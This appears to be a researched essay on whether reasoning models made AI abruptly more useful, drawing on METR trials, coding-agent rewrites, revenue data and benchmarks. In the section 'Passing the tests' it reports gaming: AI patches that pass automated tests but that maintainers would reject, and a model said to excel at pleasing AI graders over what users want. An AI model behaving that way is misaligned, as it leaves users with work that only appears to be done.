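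AI's contribution to AI research may now also be keeping the pace up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase is probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the assessment is right, deliberation may still be contributing indirectly, since the models doing the research are reasoning models.

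## Did deployed usefulness change as abruptly as the scores?

When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index jumped by about ten months' worth of progress, and scores then improved faster than before. Most people did not start using reasoning models until much later.

On 10 August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day. It had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a few days earlier. Until then, people had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, but with GPT-5, ChatGPT began selecting the model automatically.

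Almost eleven months after the release of o1-preview, about 93 percent of Plus subscribers were not using a reasoning model on a typical day, although they were paying for access to one. Willison took the figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the model menu to switch from GPT-4o. Many may not have known what the menu was for, or may not have wanted to wait for an answer. But if deliberation had dramatically improved answers to everyday questions, more subscribers would probably have discovered it.

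The August rise was abrupt because OpenAI changed a default. The rise shows that more people were getting answers from reasoning models, but not whether those people got more done.

### Over half of the tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to more than 300 models from different developers. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by November.

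The share counts every token that goes through a reasoning model, including the customer's own text, so it does not measure how much the models deliberated. If someone sends GPT-5 a long contract and asks for a one-line summary, the whole contract counts, even if the model hardly reasons.

Counting tokens instead of people or requests also gives programming a lot of weight. Programming requests often included more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, while the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input. If ten requests in a hundred had 20,000 tokens each and the other ninety had 1,500, the ten would account for about 60 percent of all tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues estimate that programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50 percent late in the year, although they only had consistent labels from May. Much of the growth in reasoning models may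 therefore have come from programming.

The models on sale also changed. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 could all reason, so customers who simply kept up with new versions began using reasoning models. By late 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had the most traffic of any reasoning model, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute partly to its competitive price.

The traffic study was written by employees of OpenRouter, which sells access to these models, and of the venture capital firm a16z, so they have an interest in describing 2025 as a turning point. The traffic counts are probably sound, but they come from one platform that appeals mainly to developers.

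### Nineteen percent slower

The first careful trial of AI on skilled programming after o1 had a discouraging result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report how METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they already contributed to. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For each one, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The researchers then estimated

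*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The estimate of *S* was 0.19, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when the developer could use it. The interval ranged from 2 to 39 percent longer.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

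The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model could reason at length, and METR put its time horizon at about an hour. A model could therefore do well on METR's tests and still slow people down on real tasks of a similar size. But the setting was hard, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well help in other settings.

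METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

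For what they are worth, METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero and overlap with the first trial's. METR nevertheless thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, probably by more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become more valuable, but the developers in the first trial had also believed AI was helping them.

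Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027.

If the multiple was 1 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it rose by 0.3 in the first 28 months, or about 0.13 a year, and by 0.7 in the next twelve. At the earlier rate, the second rise would have taken more than five years. By AI Impacts' method, that puts the multiple a little over four years ahead of the earlier trend, short of the ten years the group requires. Most of the increase since ChatGPT also came at least six months after o1-preview.

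These answers are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in 2025, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could look at public work from two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### A birthday party in October

METR's recruitment problems began as programmers moved from assistants that suggest code, like the original Copilot, to agents that write and test it themselves. This shift happened about a year after the first reasoning models appeared.

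| Date | Months after o1-preview | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 3 | OpenAI releases the full version of o1 |
| May 2025 | 8 | GitHub, the main website for sharing code, launches its Copilot Coding Agent |
| August 2025 | 11 | ChatGPT starts choosing when to use reasoning |
| October 2025 | 13 | Microsoft's .NET team suddenly gives GitHub's agent much more work |
| November 2025 | 14 | Reasoning models handle over half of OpenRouter's tokens |
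| February 2026 | 17 | Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, writes about 4 percent of the code changes saved on GitHub |
| May 2026 | 20 | Agents rewrite Bun, a program of half a million lines, in 11 days |

Microsoft published a month-by-month record of the agent's work on .NET, a set of programming tools with over seven million active users a month. An engineer gave the agent each task, and the agent produced a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The team then either merged the change or closed the request.

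| Period | Pull requests by the agent | Merged, out of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 112 | 59.5% |
| October 2025 | 86 | 58.8% |
| November 2025 | 75 | 69.0% |
| December 2025 | 87 | 72.4% |
| January 2026 | 182 | 71.2% |
| February 2026 | 196 | 69.7% |
| 1 to 22 March 2026 | 140 | 72.1% |

The number of pull requests rose from 16 in September to 86 in October, but the agent's success rate did not improve that month. Part of the increase came from one engineer who gave the agent more than 20 old problem reports in an hour. The success rate rose over the next two months and then levelled off. The team credits the rise largely to learning which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, though the models also improved. The team merged 87.1 percent of the pull requests from Microsoft's own engineers, who kept more of the difficult work for themselves.

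Use of software can evidently jump without a jump in what it can do. Once an agent's work is worth reviewing, an engineer can give it five times as many tasks from one week to the next. Some of those tasks would otherwise have waited a long time, since a fifth of the problem reports the agent worked on were more than two years old.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Engineers gave agents far larger jobs in 2026. Bun runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes.

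In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in May. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After some false starts, 64 copies of Claude worked on the rest in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for bugs.

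None of the translated code worked at first. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's tests. Those tests contain a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the team could run them on both the old and new versions.

GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent to Rust more cautiously, one component at a time. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the process involved 128 pull requests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives the cost and the estimate of what the job would have taken before agents.

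| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time with agents | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Cost of tokens | $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |

Both estimates come from engineers with a stake in the result. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an early version of the company's Fable 5 model. Stephen Toub, who led the GitHub project, works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. But the software works. Willison notes that Claude Code has run on the new Bun since 17 June, and that it starts slightly faster but users noticed hardly any other change.

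The time saved overstates the gain in usefulness, because neither project would have been a sensible use of that much human time. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was not feasible before agents, and Sumner thinks his team would never have attempted theirs. Similarly, the median respondent to METR's survey thought AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

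Rewriting an existing program also suits agents unusually well, since the old program shows what the new one should do. Gergely adds that a team needs extremely thorough tests, an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the project will go.

Ordinary software companies gained much less. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet adopted them. After a firm adopted coding agents, its programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. With the older coding assistants, the increases were 12 and 5 percent, which could be due to chance.

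But firms did not complete measurably more tasks or projects with either kind of tool. For agents, the data show that any increase was at most 12 percent, partly because reviewing the extra code became a bottleneck.

### Twelve times the revenue

Paul Christiano expected several measures to change gradually, including how much people pay for AI. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

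Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Subtracting the second quarter's $11.6 billion leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore grew by an average of about 83 percent a quarter over the winter, by 144 percent in the spring and by 47 percent in the summer.

The steepest rise came more than eighteen months after o1-preview. By then coding agents had begun to spread, which fits the evidence from programming. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, so use was growing faster than revenue.

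Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because some of Anthropic's new customers may have switched from competitors, and companies can spend a lot on AI before they find out whether it is worth the money. Still, customers probably would not have increased their spending twelvefold if they had found the models useless.

### Dividing the credit

Agents took about a year to spread after the first reasoning models arrived, and METR's first trial, during that year, found that AI slowed programmers down. If deliberation had been the only thing still missing, programmers should have become much more productive soon. The delay is easier to explain if useful agents needed deliberation along with several other things.

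One of these was the ability to use tools, which did not depend on long reasoning. In early 2025, GPT-4o mini and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models accounted for most of the tool-related traffic on OpenRouter, and of these only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length. The Bun project also shows how much automatic checking can contribute. The agents' first translation did not work at all, and they repaired it using compiler errors and failed tests.

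Deliberation probably makes such tools more valuable, because in Khan and colleagues' puzzles only the reasoning model used its programming tool to catch its own mistake. When two abilities depend on each other like this, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

Suppose that an agent's usefulness is its skill at deliberation multiplied by its skill with tools, and that both rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Usefulness goes from 0.09 to 0.81, a gain of 0.72. Improving either skill alone would have added only 0.18. Half of the gain appears only when both improve, so someone could credit either skill with anything from a quarter to three-quarters of the total.

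Training for agent work makes it even harder to separate the effect of deliberation from that of other improvements. The reinforcement learning that taught models to deliberate can also train them to do long jobs with tools, because a software project's tests can supply the reward. A new model may be better at both deliberation and long jobs, and its users cannot tell which improvement helped them.

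Price affected how widely people used agents. Few companies would spend $165,000 on a single rewrite, but a cheap model can make routine jobs worthwhile, as the popularity of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests. Even when people use an agent, they do not always want to pay for more deliberation. When GitHub (2026) made its command-line agent generally available in February, users could adjust the reasoning effort and choose faster models for quick tasks.

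Progress also continued after models could deliberate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Both models can reason, so the gain came from some improvement to reasoning models, not from their introduction.

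None of these studies switched off a model's reasoning while keeping its tools, training and price the same, so one can conclude only that deliberation was probably necessary for agents to handle long jobs, but clearly not enough.

### Programming, research and office work

Programming changed the most abruptly of the three. Within about a year, experienced developers went from working more slowly with AI to refusing to work without it, and agents took on projects that teams would not have attempted before. That is very fast for a change in how people work, but it took many months and several generations of models, and it came well after the jump in benchmark scores. Chen and Stratton measured the output of typical software firms and found that it has barely changed.

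The evidence on research is mixed. In mathematics, reasoning models went from solving school competition problems in 2024 to settling famous open problems in 2026. The change could look abrupt even if the models improved steadily, because a proof only counts as a discovery once it goes beyond what mathematicians already know.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a more gradual change in AI research. It found progress at about twice the earlier pace. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the figure was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

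If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, research would still be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI's contribution therefore seems to have grown over the year instead of arriving all at once. However, METR measured Anthropic's progress by its models' scores on well-defined tasks, so this is indirect evidence of how useful AI is in research.

AI use in ordinary office work shows no jump. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI and that the share was rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60 percent. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day.

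People find more uses for AI as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure cannot fall, since it counts everything a user has ever tried. These users joined when ChatGPT could already reason, and their use grew over months.

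In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. If deliberation had suddenly made AI profitable for ordinary businesses, many more should have begun to report an effect. The share doesn't measure whether effects grew at companies that had already reported one.

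## What limited usefulness once models could deliberate?

In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

Models like these can deliberate at length, so either they needed to deliberate more or something else limited their usefulness. A simple test is to raise a model's reasoning effort on one kind of task and change nothing else. If the results improve, too little deliberation was still part of the problem.

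### Mugs without steam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

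The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try, but on average they passed only 86 percent of the families. With four attempts at each question they could solve every family, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4 percent of the families, so its errors must be concentrated in a few of them. Concentrated errors are easier to manage, provided users know where they are. A bookkeeper whose program misreads only handwritten receipts, for example, can check just those.

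The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so models should do better on ordinary questions. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8 percent on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores.

About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on another visual test and attributed 53 percent to errors in perception, 41 percent to errors in inferring what the picture only implied, and only 5 percent to drawing a bad conclusion from the right facts. When five or more models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason, so a vote among models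 probably wouldn't help much.

Letting a model look at an image again doesn't reliably lead it to the right answer. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, models could use tools to inspect each image. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60 percent to Sol's 59. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. In July, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the exam's 85 problems at the highest effort setting, while three people averaged 96 percent.

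Models don't see worse than people in every respect, however. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where objects are, including after something has moved. On questions such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 percent and people scored 87.2. On questions such as how many objects are near another, it led by 85.6 to 71.3. (People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.)

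Poor perception limits models' usefulness at work because many documents contain images. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) has 200 tasks based on material such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and medical scans. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, met 57 percent of the harder marking criteria.

### A hundred steps

A small error rate matters more when a job is long. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes an *n*-step job with probability *p*ⁿ. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step job 37 percent of the time, and with 99.9 percent accuracy, it does so 90 percent of the time.

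The same arithmetic may explain why a model can have a long time horizon and still not be trusted much. METR usually measures time horizon as the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. If errors come at a constant rate, tasks must be about 69 times shorter (log 0.5 / log 0.99) for the model to succeed 99 percent of the time. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. Real errors are less regular, so this figure is only a rough guide.

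But *p*ⁿ assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. Suppose it makes an error in a share *e* of steps, notices and fixes a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly "corrects" a share *f* of the steps it had got right. Its chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *e*)*f*)ⁿ

| Errors per step | Errors repaired | Good steps spoiled | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 37% |
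| 1% | Half | None | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | None | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 0.1% | None | None | 90% |

A model that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Deliberation has helped a great deal with repairing errors, because reasoning models learned to go back over their work. GPT-5, for example, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. A model that repaired no mistakes would need to get 99.96 percent of steps right to have even odds of completing such a plan.

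The fourth row shows what can go wrong when a model has no good way to check its work. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed. Compilers and tests avoid much of this problem because they identify actual faults, as they did for the agents that rewrote Bun. Some mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, can't be undone.

### The saxophone lesson

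In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models can't learn on the job as people do, and that such learning contributes more to an employee's value than raw intelligence does. People build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. A new bookkeeper, for example, might take a month to learn that one supplier always sends its invoices twice, but she then remembers it. A model may learn a user's preferences during a conversation, but it starts the next one without them.

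Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

Even models that can deliberate don't automatically retain what they learn in use, because training sets their parameters and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. A chain of thought is also text, so generating one doesn't change the parameters either. It can help a model work out what went wrong, but the lesson is lost unless something saves it.

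The common remedy has been to save more text. Chatbots can store facts about a user, and coding agents can read and add to a file of instructions about a project. This works well for anything that people can put into words, such as the supplier's duplicate invoices. It also has an advantage over human memory, since many copies of a model can use the same notes at once. Notes can help a great deal within a single project. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models kept notes and read reports on their earlier experiments while working on a research problem for up to 120 hours.

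Notes help less with skills that are hard to describe, which was Patel's point. A company can train a model further on its own records, as the supplier of the customer-support tool did with old chats, but that takes a separate training run and doesn't happen during the work. When Microsoft's .NET team began to get more out of its coding agent, the engineers had done most of the learning on the job, whether or not the agent had retained anything.

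### Passing the tests

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, but a check may cover only part of what people want. METR asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

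Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not really fix the problem. On average, the share that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The share they would accept also seemed to be rising more slowly, but that result depended on which models METR included.

METR did not call this a fixed limit. The models had one attempt each and, unlike a human programmer, could not respond to comments, and the newest of them dated from 2025. Optimising for a check can still lead a model away from the user's purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

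*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgment by asking a model to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. There is no objective answer, so the labels come from the judgments of experienced people. At first, two people agreed only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements, and the researchers kept only confident judgments and pairs with clearly different scores. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77 percent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance.

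With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of models is not very reliable. The human judges also discussed their answers before settling on them, which the models could not do. But more deliberation may help, since Fable 5 scored 48 percent at low effort and 60 percent at maximum effort.

TasteVal measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments. The model gets a research problem and designs one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same on eight problems, and calculated

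compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, against the best expert attempt on each problem. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

The multiplier of the best models had been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so models were getting much quicker at reaching a given result. But their final scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

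The two tests differ most in feedback. A model in TasteVal can try an idea, measure the result and change course, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, clear results. In TASTE, a model has to judge whether an idea is worth trying. The target also differs, because a model could disagree with the researchers in TASTE and be right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence that models' unusual ideas are mostly just weaker. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using papers available up to 2025, and the benchmark compared these with researchers' 2026 papers. The models often chose similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers for presentation and furthest behind for expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper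 did worst.

### Thinking about the stock market

Some questions are hard because the model lacks the information needed to answer them. Noam Brown's example was someone's date of birth. Share prices are a less obvious case, since there is always more to say about a company.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three small models rank 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated fund bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest, held each position for five days and paid 0.1 percent whenever it bought or sold. The models worked from price and trading figures, from news, or from news with the companies' names removed. Each comparison changed only the reasoning effort, from none (or the lowest available for Gemini) to low.

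The table shows how much the extra reasoning changed the daily return, in hundredths of a percentage point, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Figures | News | News without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

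Every interval includes zero, but the intervals are wide enough that the results don't rule out a gain that an investor would care about. Chen and Wang repeated the experiment on 48 of the dates and found one clear effect. Across three runs of DeepSeek on news without names, low effort reduced returns by about 0.09 points a day compared with no reasoning. On the same dates, DeepSeek at maximum effort did not reliably beat no reasoning with any of the three kinds of information.

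Chen and Wang don't claim to know why. Longer reasoning may give too much weight to a weak story in the news, or talk the model out of a good first judgment. But information theory sets a limit on what it could achieve. If *Y* is the future return, *X* is everything the model has to go on, including its training, and *Z* is whatever it writes, then

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Thinking can't add information about the outcome that wasn't already in *X*. In a maths problem, the question fixes the answer, so *X* already contains everything needed and the model only lacks computation. With share prices, *X* probably says little about the next five days, however long the model studies it.

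Deliberation may help an agent look for more information. But when agents developed and tested trading strategies in *Quant-Arena* (2026), six of the nine models got their best scores below their highest effort setting. Of 38 combinations of model and effort, 13 made money. Only one, Sol at medium effort, beat the market, returning 18.4 percent to the market's 17.1 percent.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found much the same on four other benchmarks. The benefit of more effort depended on the task, but the cost rose regardless.

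### Two and a half weeks without Fable

The organisation around a model may also keep a better one from making much difference. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and developers who had been using it mostly went back to Opus 4.8 until 1 July. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as an accidental experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that the rate at which developers got work merged barely changed, and that adopting a coding agent at all had made far more difference than the choice of model.

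The interruption was short and the evidence is observational, but it contrasts with METR's pilot, in which people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6. One possible reason is that the amount of work merged also depends on how quickly colleagues review it, which Chen and Stratton had found to be a bottleneck at ordinary software firms.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect limits of this kind to determine how quickly AI changes society as a whole. They think AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took two years and trials took eight, instant discovery would shorten the process only from ten years to eight. They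 see this as a reason to ask how testing could become faster, not to dismiss AI.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues in reply that this comparison understates how great the changes from superintelligent AI could be.

The more specific reply is that AI could automate AI research, which mostly happens on computers inside a few companies and needs no hospital or regulator to change first. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, represents this with an equation for the efficiency of AI software, *S*:

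growth rate of *S* = (research taste × experiments run) / *S*^*β*

Here *β* is how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. If better software raises research taste faster than *S*^*β* grows, each improvement speeds up the next. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the model, the probability that improving taste alone would cause this acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that their eight problems represent research at the leading companies.

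Kapoor and colleagues doubt the second assumption. They see a "growing chasm" between what models can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether models' judgment improves on problems without quick feedback, where models still trail people on TASTE and IdeaTaste.

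Even if the forecasters are right about research inside AI companies, the benefits elsewhere could take longer. A much more capable model might design a better drug, or find ways to test it with fewer trials, but a regulator would still have to accept the results. More deliberation can help a company plan such changes but can't make the people involved agree to them.
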